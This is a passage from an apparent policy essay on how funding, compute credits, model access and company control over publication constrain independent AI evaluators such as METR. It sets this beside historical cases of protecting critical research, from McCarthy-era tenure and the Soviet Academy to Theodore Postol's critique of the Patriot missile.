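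Researchers have measured the link between funding and findings in other industries. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found that studies of drugs and medical devices were about 27% more likely to report favourable results when the manufacturer sponsored them. The usual checks of a study's quality did not explain the difference. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking and found that 94% of those by authors with ties to the tobacco industry concluded that passive smoking was harmless, compared with 13% of the rest. These figures don't show that money changed anyone's mind, since the companies may have chosen people who already agreed with them.

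The best-known figures for AI count financial ties rather than measure their effects. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked at AI professors at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies. Companies may fund these researchers because they are good, so the figures don't show whether funded professors find fewer faults. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also argue largely by analogy with tobacco, soft drinks and fossil fuels.

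Their most specific evidence on technology is a difference in statistical standards between studies of Facebook. In an internal study of benefits to users' well-being, Meta accepted a result if chance alone would produce one at least as strong up to 10% of the time. A set of studies on the 2020 election, which looked for harms, used a stricter standard. One of them found that votes for Trump fell by 2.6% among people who left the platform. Chance alone would produce a result that strong 1.5% of the time, or 7.6% after a correction for the number of outcomes tested, and the researchers reported no significant effect. The corrected result would still have met Meta's 10% standard. The correction is good practice, so the comparison doesn't prove that anyone meant to hide a harm. But someone who read only one of the studies would not notice the difference in standards.

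### Computing credits

The Mount Sinai team needed only 960 prompts and an ordinary web page to test ChatGPT Health. An AI agent costs much more to test because it may work on one task for hours. Many academics rely on credits for such work, which let them use a company's models or computers for free up to a limit. The company can reduce the credits, let them expire or close the scheme. Credits also tend to influence what researchers study, since researchers can usually spend them only on that company's own service.

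A shortage of credits can also change a study's results. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens, and a group wants to give it 50 hacking tasks with five attempts at each, or 250 attempts in all. With a budget of 10 million tokens per attempt, the study costs $25,000. With 100 million, it costs $250,000. If the company offers $25,000 in credits, the group will run the smaller version. In the British test described earlier, this tenfold increase improved performance by up to 59%, so the smaller study could badly understate how dangerous the model is.

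The company in this example has not interfered with the evaluation and may have thought its offer was generous. A small budget would not always help the company, because it would make the model look worse than it is on a test of useful skills. An evaluator can limit the harm by publishing the budget and saying that the score is a minimum, but headlines will often omit this.

### Access to models

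In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a model for writing computer code. Researchers had used Codex in about 100 papers, and the withdrawal would have prevented outsiders from reproducing the results. OpenAI had newer models to offer and did not appear to be trying to silence anyone. After complaints, it kept Codex available to researchers.

Social media researchers lost access more permanently. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recount that most large platforms gave academics extensive data in the mid-2010s. Facebook tightened its rules after it emerged in 2018 that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained millions of users' data through an academic's app. Twitter ended free access in 2023, soon after Elon Musk bought it. Facebook had a sound privacy reason and Twitter wanted revenue, but in both cases outside researchers could no longer check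 what the companies said about themselves.

Evaluators may also soften their work to avoid losing access, which is hard to document because they seldom admit it. METR has been unusually open about this. In its pilot assessment of four AI developers in early 2026, any company could withdraw without public disclosure until it approved the release of its information. METR reported that its need for good relations with the companies affected this design and some later decisions. It objected to relatively few redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions. Leaving out weak claims is normally good editing, but an evaluator may apply a stricter standard to claims that would annoy a company.

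METR takes no money from AI companies, and by August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Its funding is therefore far more secure than that of most university groups, but it still felt this pressure. Replacing company grants with public or charitable money would not make an evaluator independent of the companies if it still needs their unreleased models.

### Future jobs

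In 2004, 21% of new doctoral graduates in AI took jobs in industry. By 2020 almost 70% did, according to *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. Stanford University's AI Index put the figure at about 71% for 2022, with 20% going to universities. Most of the rise came long before the federal cuts of 2025, so the cuts can't have caused it, but they may have made academic jobs even less attractive.

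A company can withhold a job offer or an internship without giving a reason. A doctoral student who hopes to work for a particular developer might test a rival's model instead, or describe a fault more mildly. But a student with several possible employers can risk offending one of them, and finding an impressive fault can help a student get hired. The figures on graduates show where people went, but not whether the prospect of a job there changed their research. A useful study would compare the evaluations that people published shortly before joining a developer with those of similar researchers who never joined one.

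Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that researchers who move to industry generally sign extensive confidentiality agreements and need approval to publish. Timnit Gebru, who wrote *Gender Shades* with Joy Buolamwini, later joined Google and helped write a paper on the risks of large language models. In 2020, Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru says Google then fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation.

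Evaluators and developers also know one another socially. METR discloses, in a passage quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, and disclosing them helps readers judge the work. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

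### Who designs a test and who can run it

Money, computing power and access are often in different hands. Adan and colleagues developed a framework for sorting out who controls what, and used it on twelve African evaluation projects and three international testing exercises. It has four dimensions:

- *Power* concerns who decides what to test and how, and who controls the computers, data, money and models.
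- *Access* concerns the terms on which an evaluator can use those resources, such as time limits and rules on publication.
- *Adequacy* concerns whether the test is rigorous enough and suits the place where people will use the system.
- *Independence* concerns whether the evaluator can choose a target, publish the results and continue the work without anyone's approval.

The power to design a test can be divided into two levels. One party may set the framework, including what counts as harm and how to score it, while another contributes questions or translations. A company could therefore invite professors to write hundreds of questions and still keep control of the most important decisions.

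They also count a charitable grant as the evaluator's own resource, because the donor can't take it back at will during the funded period, but count credits from a provider as only partly the evaluator's own. Under this rule, the grants that the US NSF terminated in 2025 would look more like credits than secure grants.

Adan and colleagues started the African part of the study with more than 200 sources from November 2022 to December 2025, assessed 47 and kept 12 projects. Most had lead institutions in Kenya, Uganda, South Africa or Rwanda, or belonged to pan-African networks, while four had leaders based elsewhere. There are four arrangements, depending on who designed a test and who controlled its resources.

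| Arrangement | Who designs the test | Who controls the resources | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Others, wholly or partly | Others | Kenya's AI Safety Institute in joint testing |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or the resources are missing | AfroBench, a test of models in African languages |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least partly, but on a limited scale | Lelapa AI, a South African company |
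| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | The EU's AI Office in joint testing |

The African projects fell into the first three. Adan and colleagues found that no team without control of the resources was fully independent, but this partly follows from their definition. They count the ability to keep testing as part of independence, so a team that relies on someone else's credits could hardly be rated fully independent. They also worked from public documents, which may not record informal help or pressure.

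Adan and colleagues recorded the role of all ten members of an international network of AI safety institutes in the three joint exercises it had published. In each exercise, the institutes that led the work also ran the models, while others supplied languages, data or tasks. Most members are from rich countries, which suggests that poverty is not the only cause of this division of work. Kenya, the only African member, progressed from labelling data to designing tasks.

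Two of the twelve African projects avoided the problem by not running models. One criticised an existing medical benchmark and the other reviewed research on AI in African universities. Both are among the few cases in which African researchers had full control of the framework. University groups that lose their funding could do the same kind of work. The Macquarie researchers did so when they examined the Mount Sinai archive, although they still needed to run other models to finish their argument.

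### The promise of embedded evaluators

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, who would check its safety practices and report incidents. He also said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), a Reuters story.

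On 18 September Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on developing this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that no standards exist yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic is paying Accenture, though it said that money from a common pool or a government would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Accenture also has another commercial interest, because it and Anthropic announced a joint business group in December 2025 to bring Claude to Accenture's clients. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but the team doing the evaluation may feel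 less secure.

Reuters reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought much more control than their public promises suggested. Two people familiar with the talks said that until at least 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). The sources were anonymous, and people on one side of a negotiation may describe the other side's opening position as its final one.

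The companies did not entirely deny the account. Anthropic told Reuters that its established evaluators pick their own methods and decide what to publish. Newer firms are still getting to know its models, so for now it reserves a right to check their reports and sign them off. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports. By its account, it normally takes out confidential details, and evaluators can tell readers if it has cut a lot.

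Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. But Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

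METR's reviews that autumn offer some evidence of how its arrangements with Anthropic work. On 20 October, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automating AI research. For this review, Anthropic had the right to redact private information, and METR had the right to say that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended heavily on the missing material.

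An evaluator that Anthropic controlled would probably not have published either criticism, so Gyges is too dismissive in concluding that METR cannot be a meaningful check. Gyges also offers little support for the suggestion that embedding METR looks like an attempt to evade oversight. But Gyges is right that Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time. The reviews show what METR could publish while Anthropic wanted to be seen cooperating, and a finding that threatened the release of an important product would be a harder test of METR's independence.

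### What trade secrets can justify

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some information private. The information could help people misuse the models, or it could be commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Both companies also fear that embedded evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. The fear is reasonable, because employee-like access to a leading developer would be very valuable to its competitors, and attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed in a security update that in 2026 attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense, and later tried and failed to reach its internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information but called both incidents near-misses.

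These concerns justify some restrictions much better than others.

| Restriction | Does the need for secrecy justify it? | Cost to the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Secure equipment, and secrets shared only with those who need them | Yes | Small |
| Removing a specific training method or security weakness from a report | Yes, if the report discloses that something is missing | Readers can't check part of the evidence |
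| Barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once | Partly, for the individuals involved | Fewer qualified people, and less comparison between companies |
| Having company staff watch evaluators at work | Partly, where they handle the most valuable secrets | Employees may not speak freely |
| Approval of the whole report | No | The company can remove criticism that contains no secrets |
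| Leaving an assessment without any public notice | No | The public can't tell a bad result from a cancelled project |

METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026).

Anthropic signs off new firms' reports to prevent mistakes as much as to protect secrets, and a newcomer could misread how a model works. But the company could point out errors without holding a veto. In METR's pilot, the four developers received a draft of the public report a week before publication and could comment on it. METR made minor corrections, but no developer had the right to approve the text.

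The hardest disputes are about information that is both secret and necessary. One person told Reuters that an evaluator may need the same information to explain a risk that a developer regards as crucial intellectual property. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives a reason to expect this. Developers report good scores on safety tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training merely taught the model to do well on them. To settle the question, an evaluator might have to describe the training, which is among the things developers most want to protect. If that description were redacted, the public would have the evaluator's opinion but little of the evidence. Cotra argues that this is a poor basis for safety standards while the science is so young.

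American export rules could help universities resist AI companies' control over publication. The rules exempt "fundamental research", which lets universities share most of their work with foreign students and staff. A project can lose the exemption if the university lets a sponsor control publication, but the sponsor may still check a draft if it is looking only for proprietary information that it supplied. An AI company that wanted only to protect its secrets could accept that limit. If a company insisted on approving the whole report, the university might have to keep some foreign researchers off the project.

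So far the companies have mostly looked outside universities for close partners. Besides METR and Accenture, Anthropic named SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, as an evaluator, and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### The British institute's access to new models

Even a publicly funded evaluator can lose access to models before their release, as Britain's AI Security Institute did in September 2026. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to certain American organisations while it worked with the US government to expand access. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports that the institute would not receive the companies'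 new models for testing either.

This was because the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both developers not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic appeared to have complied.

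A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before the models went to partners. The official also gave a reason unrelated to security: "Because they're American companies". The security aim is sensible for models that are good at hacking, and could justify a short delay. It is a weaker argument for withholding a model from a close ally until after its public release. The institute can then test the model as any customer can, but any faults it finds will come too late for the developer to fix them before people start using it.

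According to Bloomberg, the US government had gone further earlier in the year by blocking Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Under a restriction like that, a professor at a US university might be allowed to use a model while the foreign doctoral students in her laboratory were not.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request. American developers could again give the institute early access without defying the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment.

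## What protected critical research in past cases

The British institute regained its early access because the American officials who had blocked it changed their minds, and they could block it again. Some scholars in earlier conflicts had protection that depended less on the goodwill of the people putting pressure on them. Each of these safeguards failed in at least one case, and several protected the researcher too slowly to save the research.

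### Tenure and the professors' association

During the early Cold War, congressional committees and state legislatures summoned hundreds of American academics to answer questions about Communist ties. About a hundred lost their jobs, according to Ellen Schrecker's history *No Ivory Tower*. Tenure helped many of the others keep theirs, because it required universities to state a cause and hold a hearing before dismissing them.

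The cases of two Harvard researchers show the difference that rank could make. Wendell Furry, a tenured physicist, and Leon Kamin, a research assistant, both refused to give Senator Joseph McCarthy the names of former Communist associates. Harvard put Furry on probation for three years but kept him, and its president publicly rejected McCarthy's demand to fire him. Kamin had to start his career elsewhere. The Harvard Crimson later recounted that many of the university's untenured staff were in danger of losing their jobs.

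Tenure failed to protect professors when universities expanded the grounds for dismissal. In 1949, after a legislative inquiry, the University of Washington dismissed three tenured professors and put three others on probation. Geiger's *Witch Hunting in the Universities* describes this pattern as widely repeated. A faculty committee had recommended keeping two of the three dismissed professors, and only 103 of about 700 faculty signed a letter of protest. In 1953 the Association of American Universities, which represented leading research universities, declared that Communist Party membership "extinguishes the right to a university position". It also said that professors who invoked the Fifth Amendment, the constitutional right not to incriminate oneself, bore a heavy burden of proving their fitness to teach. After that, a university could hold a procedurally correct hearing whose outcome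 was nearly certain.

Schrecker explains in *Blacklists and Other Economic Sanctions* that one body usually identified the suspects and another fired them. Administrators who sincerely deplored McCarthy could therefore also carry out the punishment while telling themselves that they were not doing his work. But a determined university could protect even someone without tenure. Johns Hopkins kept the China scholar Owen Lattimore, who was only a lecturer, through two federal indictments. Schrecker had credited Lattimore's survival to tenure, and Woodward corrects her.

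The AAUP, the professors' association, was supposed to defend these rules, mainly by investigating universities and censuring those that broke them. By its own account, it was relatively inactive from 1949 to 1955. Tiede (2016) concedes in *Quincy Wright on Academic Freedom and "Americanism"* that it published no reports on dismissals in those years. New York University dismissed Lyman Bradley, the tenured head of its German department, in April 1951, and the AAUP took five years to open an investigation, according to *The AAUP, Academic Freedom, and the Cold War*. The AAUP did so little partly because it relied heavily on its general secretary, Ralph Himstead, who became unable to do his job, and nobody replaced him.

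In March 1956 an AAUP committee reported on 18 institutions. It held that neither Communist Party membership nor use of the Fifth Amendment was enough to justify dismissal. The next month the AAUP's convention censured six of the institutions, including the University of California, whose professors had won their case over the loyalty oath four years earlier. A delegate from Ohio State called the move premature. William Heckle of Rutgers replied, "For four long years the Rutgers chapter has fought this fight alone." Clymer notes in *A.A.U.P. States Academic Freedom Standards* that a censure had no legal force, though some professors refused to join a censured college.

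Most dismissed professors found no academic work for nearly ten years, and either left the country or gave up scholarship, as Schrecker writes in *Protecting the Myth of the Ivory Tower*. Tenure offers little protection when the target is a whole institution. In the AAUP's *Worse Than McCarthyism* (2025), Schrecker observes that the investigators of the 1950s went after individual professors for their politics outside work, whereas the federal government now puts pressure on everything a campus does.

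### What the courts decided, and when

Kamin and Furry both escaped conviction for contempt of Congress. In January 1956, two years after Kamin's refusal, a federal judge acquitted him because McCarthy's subcommittee had no authority to investigate privately run defence plants, not because scholars had a right to keep silent. Prosecutors then dropped the case against Furry. Congress could have removed this protection by giving a committee wider powers.

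The Supreme Court first discussed academic freedom at length in *Sweezy v. New Hampshire* (1957). Paul Sweezy, a Marxist economist, had given a guest lecture at the University of New Hampshire in 1954. The state's attorney general, acting for the legislature, demanded to know what he had said, and a court held Sweezy in contempt for refusing to answer. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to two. Four of the six justices praised academic freedom but ruled on the narrower ground that nothing showed the legislature had wanted these answers. Justice Felix Frankfurter, joined by one colleague, went further and argued that a university must be free to decide for itself who may teach, what they may teach, how they teach it and whom to admit.

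*Sweezy* settled little. Two years later, in *Barenblatt v. United States* (1959), the Court voted five to four to uphold the contempt conviction of a former Vassar College instructor who had refused to tell a House committee whether he was a Communist. He went to prison for six months.

In 1949 New York passed a law to remove disloyal teachers from its public schools and colleges, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1952. When the University of Buffalo later joined the state system, its staff had to certify that they were not Communists. Harry Keyishian, an English instructor on a one-year contract, refused, and the university did not renew his contract. In *Keyishian v. Board of Regents* (1967), the Court struck down the central provisions by five votes to four. It found the ban on "seditious" words so vague that teachers could not know what was safe to say and would therefore avoid anything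 doubtful. It also held that the state could not dismiss people merely for belonging to an organisation, without showing that they intended to further its unlawful aims.

*Keyishian* protected even an instructor without tenure, which neither the AAUP nor most universities had managed to do. But the ruling came 18 years after New York passed the loyalty law at issue, when Keyishian was already teaching elsewhere and few legislatures were still looking for Communists. It protected people from punishment for their views but gave no one a right to research money.

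Judges have since acted faster. David Rabban, a law professor at the University of Texas, gives two examples in the European Science-Media Hub's *Interview with Prof. David Rabban on the challenges for academic freedom* (2026). One 2025 ruling upheld Harvard's right to make its own educational decisions, which is close to Frankfurter's idea. The other, on the University of California, upheld the professors' own rights. If a university gives in to the government, it can't use its rights to help its faculty, but the professors can still use theirs.

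### The Soviet Academy's secret ballot

Soviet scientists had no independent courts to protect them, but members of the Academy of Sciences chose new members by secret ballot. In June 1964 the Academy's biologists nominated Nikolai Nuzhdin, a close ally of Trofim Lysenko, for full membership. The whole Academy had to confirm the choice, and several members spoke against it. One of them, the physicist Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, blamed Lysenko and Nuzhdin for the backwardness of Soviet biology and the persecution of real scientists. More than a hundred members voted against Nuzhdin and about two dozen voted for him.

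Zhores Medvedev, the biologist who wrote the underground history of Lysenko's rise, recalled in *Andrei Sakharov's Return* that the speech put the Academy on course for conflict with the government. Khrushchev, who still favoured Lysenko, was furious and talked of abolishing the Academy, but he lost power that October before he could act. The Academy had stopped one appointment, but it might have lost its independence as a result if Khrushchev had stayed in power longer.

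The ballot had been secret under Stalin too, when the Academy elected Lysenko in 1939. A secret ballot conceals how each member voted but not the result, so it offers little protection if the state is willing to punish the whole institution. By 1964 members risked a reprimand or a smaller budget rather than prison.

Sakharov's own membership in the Academy was more durable. The government removed him from secret work in 1968 after he published an essay on peace and freedom of thought, and in 1980 it banished him to the closed city of Gorky without a trial. Yet the Academy never expelled him, and he continued to draw a member's salary. Expelling him would have required another secret vote. The Academy did not defend him either, and in 1973 forty members signed a public letter condemning him.

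The Academy's members could also disagree with its leaders. In January 1989 the governing board left Sakharov off its list of candidates for the new Soviet parliament, but physicists at his institute nominated him anyway (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Physicists Support Sakharov’s Parliament Bid*). Members then voted down most of the board's list and elected Sakharov in April. But self-government could also allow prejudice. After a 1992 election shut out Jewish and minority candidates, the Academy's president warned that such bias would hasten the departure of Russia's scientists (Los Angeles Times, *Russian Science Group Excludes Jews, Minorities*).

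### Did the bomb save Soviet physics?

In the late 1940s, the Soviet authorities seemed likely to suppress physics as they had suppressed genetics. Ideologists attacked relativity and quantum mechanics as "idealist", and from December 1948 a committee prepared a national conference that would have condemned physicists who defended them. The authorities cancelled it in March 1949, shortly before it was to open. In the best-known explanation, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the atomic project, told its political chief, Lavrenty Beria, that there would be no bomb without these theories. Stalin is supposed to have said that he could always shoot the physicists later, and to have agreed to leave them in peace.

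The story rests on recollections written down long afterwards, and historians have not found a document in which Stalin or Beria gives this reason. David Holloway, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet bomb, broadly accepts the story. Alexei Kojevnikov gives more weight to the rivalry between physicists at Moscow University and those in the Academy, which had left the organisers without an agreed line to announce. Both explanations could be right, since officials had more reason to abandon a badly prepared meeting if it also threatened a weapons programme.

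The evidence is better for a later episode. In June 1952 the navy's newspaper printed an attack on "reactionary Einsteinism". That December, eleven physicists, including Sakharov, wrote to Beria that the article was ignorant and that Soviet physics could not solve its most important problems without relativity. Beria would have understood that these included nuclear weapons. The purge did not happen, and sakharov.space's *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing* credits the letter. But Stalin died less than three months later and several other campaigns ended too, so nobody can tell how much the letter achieved.

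Being useful to the state did protect some individuals. In 1948 Sakharov told a secret-police general that he would not join the Communist Party because he objected to its mass arrests, and he was not punished. But he then spent 18 years at a weapons centre surrounded by barbed wire, where prisoners built the roads and houses. The state chose his subject, kept most of his results secret and barred him from meetings with foreign scientists who wanted to limit nuclear weapons. Other specialists worked under worse terms. Andrei Tupolev, a leading aircraft designer, developed a bomber while a prisoner.

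Senior scientists also made political concessions in return for protection. *President of Stalin's Academy* (Kojevnikov, 1996) describes how Sergei Vavilov, the Academy president, publicly endorsed Lysenko and delivered the political speeches that the state required. This kind of protection covers work the state needs and lasts only while the state needs it, so it doesn't help a researcher who finds that a weapon the state favours does not work.

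### Refuge abroad

Some scholars who could not stay in their posts continued their work abroad. The Academic Assistance Council, which British academics founded in May 1933, gave grants to scholars whom the Nazis had dismissed and helped them find new posts. Its successor, Cara, estimates that the organization rescued between 1,500 and 2,000 people in its early years. Sixteen of them later won Nobel Prizes.

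In New York, the Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced Foreign Scholars received about 6,000 applications between 1933 and 1945 and helped 335 people, fewer than 6%. A university had to ask for a particular scholar, and the committee then gave the university part of the scholar's salary. During the Depression, the committee also mostly avoided funding younger scholars so as not to take jobs from young Americans. These rules made the programme acceptable to universities, but they favoured people who were already well known.

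Alvin Johnson, who headed the New School for Social Research in New York, raised money for a new faculty made up of refugees instead of placing them one at a time. It opened in 1933 as the University in Exile, with about a dozen social scientists. By 1945 the New School had sponsored more than 180 refugee scholars. Keeping a group together helped research because its members could teach students and run a journal as well as finish their own books.

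American immigration law excluded many others. It let professors enter outside the national quotas only if they had taught for the two years immediately before they applied. Under a strict reading, the longer Nazi laws had kept a scholar out of work, the harder it was to qualify. Leonore Brecher, a biologist in Vienna, looked for a post abroad without success, and the Nazis murdered her near Minsk in 1942.

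The United States also produced academic refugees. The University of Michigan fired the mathematician Chandler Davis after he refused to answer a congressional committee's questions, and he went to prison after years in the courts. He later took a job at the University of Toronto and, like the scholars in the other cases, left the country where he had come under political pressure.

### Several funders and private endowments

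Researchers with more than one source of funding can keep working if they lose one. While the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention avoided gun research, the Joyce Foundation in Chicago kept funding some of it. Garen Wintemute, an emergency doctor at the University of California, Davis, spent more than $1 million of his own money on his studies. In 2016 California gave his university $5 million over five years for a research centre on gun violence. This funding kept a few experienced researchers in the field, who could train others when federal money returned. It was far less than a large federal programme could have spent.

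Zdencanovic and Myers recommend that universities seek private donations to offset political risk, but federal funding would be hard to replace. American universities spent about $109 billion on research in the 2023 fiscal year, with about 55% coming from the federal government and about 6% from non-profit funders. Non-profits would have had to give about ten times as much as they did to replace all the federal money.

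Even Harvard could not easily use its record endowment to replace federal research grants. Its federal research funding was about $686 million in fiscal year 2024. After the government froze its grants in 2025, Harvard set aside $250 million for affected research, enough for a little over four months at that rate. The endowment was worth about $53 billion, but donors had restricted roughly 80% of it to particular purposes. The remaining $10.6 billion could in theory have replaced the federal grants for 15 years, but Harvard already relied on income from that money for salaries and student aid, and would have had to cut those to pay for laboratories.

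An endowment therefore mainly gives a university time to argue or sue. Governments can also shrink it. In July 2025, Congress raised the top tax rate on the richest private universities' investment income from 1.4% to 8%. Donors can also press a university to remove a scholar, as Stanford's co-founder did when she had Edward Ross forced out in 1900.

These limits matter less for a small project. A foundation that could never replace a university's federal grants could easily fund one evaluation group for several years. The group would be safest with grants that end at different times, so that a single refused renewal could not close it.

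### A written right to speak

Government scientists usually have less freedom to speak than professors, because they work for the body they might embarrass. In Canada, Stephen Harper's Conservative government tightened the rules on talking to journalists. In 2011 officials stopped Kristina Miller, a fisheries scientist, from giving interviews about her paper in *Science* on the decline of wild salmon. The government replied to critics that its scientists gave many interviews and published freely, and that ministers should speak for their departments. Any government needs some rule of that kind, since people can easily mistake a scientist's opinion for official policy.

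In June 2013 the scientists' union, the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada, had a polling firm survey 15,398 federal scientists, of whom 4,069 (26%) replied. Of those who replied, 90% felt they could not speak freely to the media about their work, and 37% said someone had prevented them from answering a question from the public or the media in the past five years. In addition, 24% said they had been directly asked to leave out or alter information for non-scientific reasons.

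Harper lost the October 2015 election, and within weeks the new Liberal government announced that scientists could speak. The union wanted protection that would outlast the new government. In agreements negotiated from late 2016, it won clauses giving scientists the right to speak about science and their own research without being official spokespeople, subject to the public service's code of ethics. A later government could quickly reverse a minister's announcement, but it would have to renegotiate or override a collective agreement. Scientists can also file a grievance if a manager ignores the agreement.

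The union repeated the survey in 2017 and received about 3,000 replies.

| Share of respondents who said that | 2013 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| they could not speak freely to the media about their work | 90% | 53% |
| they would face retaliation for publicly criticising a harmful decision by their department | 86% | 73% |

The improvement is large for ordinary interviews and much smaller for criticism, which makes sense because the clauses cover a scientist's research more clearly than criticism of a department's decision. Managers may also have kept their old habits after the rules changed. People with complaints may have been more likely to answer the survey both times. The survey also can't separate the effect of the clauses from that of the change of government, so a real test would require a government that wanted its scientists to be quiet.

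### Theodore Postol and the Patriot missile

The dispute over the Patriot missile is unusually close to AI evaluation, since an outsider tested a company's product that a government was praising. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army fired Patriots, originally designed as anti-aircraft weapons, at about 44 of the Scud ballistic missiles that Iraq launched at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Television pictures of the explosions seemed to show near-perfect success, and President George H. W. Bush called the Patriot proof that missile defence worked.

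The official success rate then fell repeatedly. The Army put it at 96% in March 1991 and at 69% in May. In April 1992 it claimed success against 70% of the Scuds over Saudi Arabia and 40% of those over Israel. There were about 28 Scuds in the first group and 16 in the second, so the combined rate was 26 out of 44, or 59%. The Army counted a few of these 26 as successes even though the warheads survived, because it believed a Patriot had deflected or weakened the Scuds.

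Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a former Pentagon adviser, began with damage reports from Israel. In an article in *International Security* in the winter of 1991–92, he pointed out that damage there had been slightly greater after the Patriots arrived than before. The difference was too small to prove that the Patriots had increased the damage, but it was hard to reconcile with a success rate of 96%.

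He and his MIT colleague George Lewis then collected television recordings of the interceptions. An ordinary video camera takes 30 pictures a second, and a Scud high in the atmosphere moved nearly 70 metres between pictures. A Patriot had to explode within about 5 to 10 metres of the warhead to destroy it. The tapes were far too coarse to confirm a hit, so the two men looked for obvious misses.

They measured distance in steps of 70 metres, which is how far the Scud travelled between pictures, and counted a clear miss only when the explosion first appeared at least three steps from the warhead. Because the explosion might have happened just after the previous picture, the true distance could have been only two steps, or 140 metres. That is still at least 14 times the distance at which it could do any damage. When the explosion covered the Scud on the screen, they did not estimate a distance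 and relied on what happened next, such as a bright flash when the warhead reached the ground.

In the most complete recordings, Postol and Lewis counted 24 clear misses in 32 Patriot attempts to intercept 17 Scuds. After adding less complete recordings of 12 more Scuds, they judged that the Patriot had failed against 28 of the 29 and were uncertain about the other. They saw no clear sign that a Patriot had destroyed any warhead.

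### The attempt to classify his work

Raytheon, which made the Patriot, argued that Postol's article drew on secret material. He had a security clearance and had attended two classified briefings at the company, so the suspicion had some basis. Postol said he had used only public sources. In March 1992 a Defense Department investigator came to his office, told him the government considered the published article classified, and warned that he could lose his clearance if he discussed it in public, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Patriot Critic Says Pentagon Attempted to Intimidate Him*.

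Officials had told Postol that he could be punished for repeating what was in his article, which anyone could read in a library, but he testified to a House committee anyway. The committee's chairman, John Conyers, asked military officials why they had classified the article. A week later the Pentagon dropped the investigation, saying it could not determine whether the article came from secret information or from Postol's knowledge of physics. An Army spokesman denied any attempt to intimidate him.

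### Was his method sound?

At the same hearing, Peter Zimmerman, a physicist at a Washington research institute, argued that slow cameras would nearly always show a Patriot exploding behind the Scud, even after a hit. Charles Zraket, a former head of the defence research company MITRE, said that live warheads would have caused unmistakable devastation, and that the lack of it showed the Patriots had worked. Both men used charts and tapes that Raytheon had prepared, according to the House Committee on Governmental Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* (1992). In response to Zraket's argument, the committee noted that many Scuds had landed in the sea, the desert or thinly populated areas.

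Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), also doubted the tapes. *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992), a letter from GAO to a Republican congressman, reported that experts in universities, industry and government thought such recordings could not be used to count hits and misses. The recordings did not show depth, and editors might have spliced different engagements together. GAO collected these opinions but did not do its own technical review of the videos.

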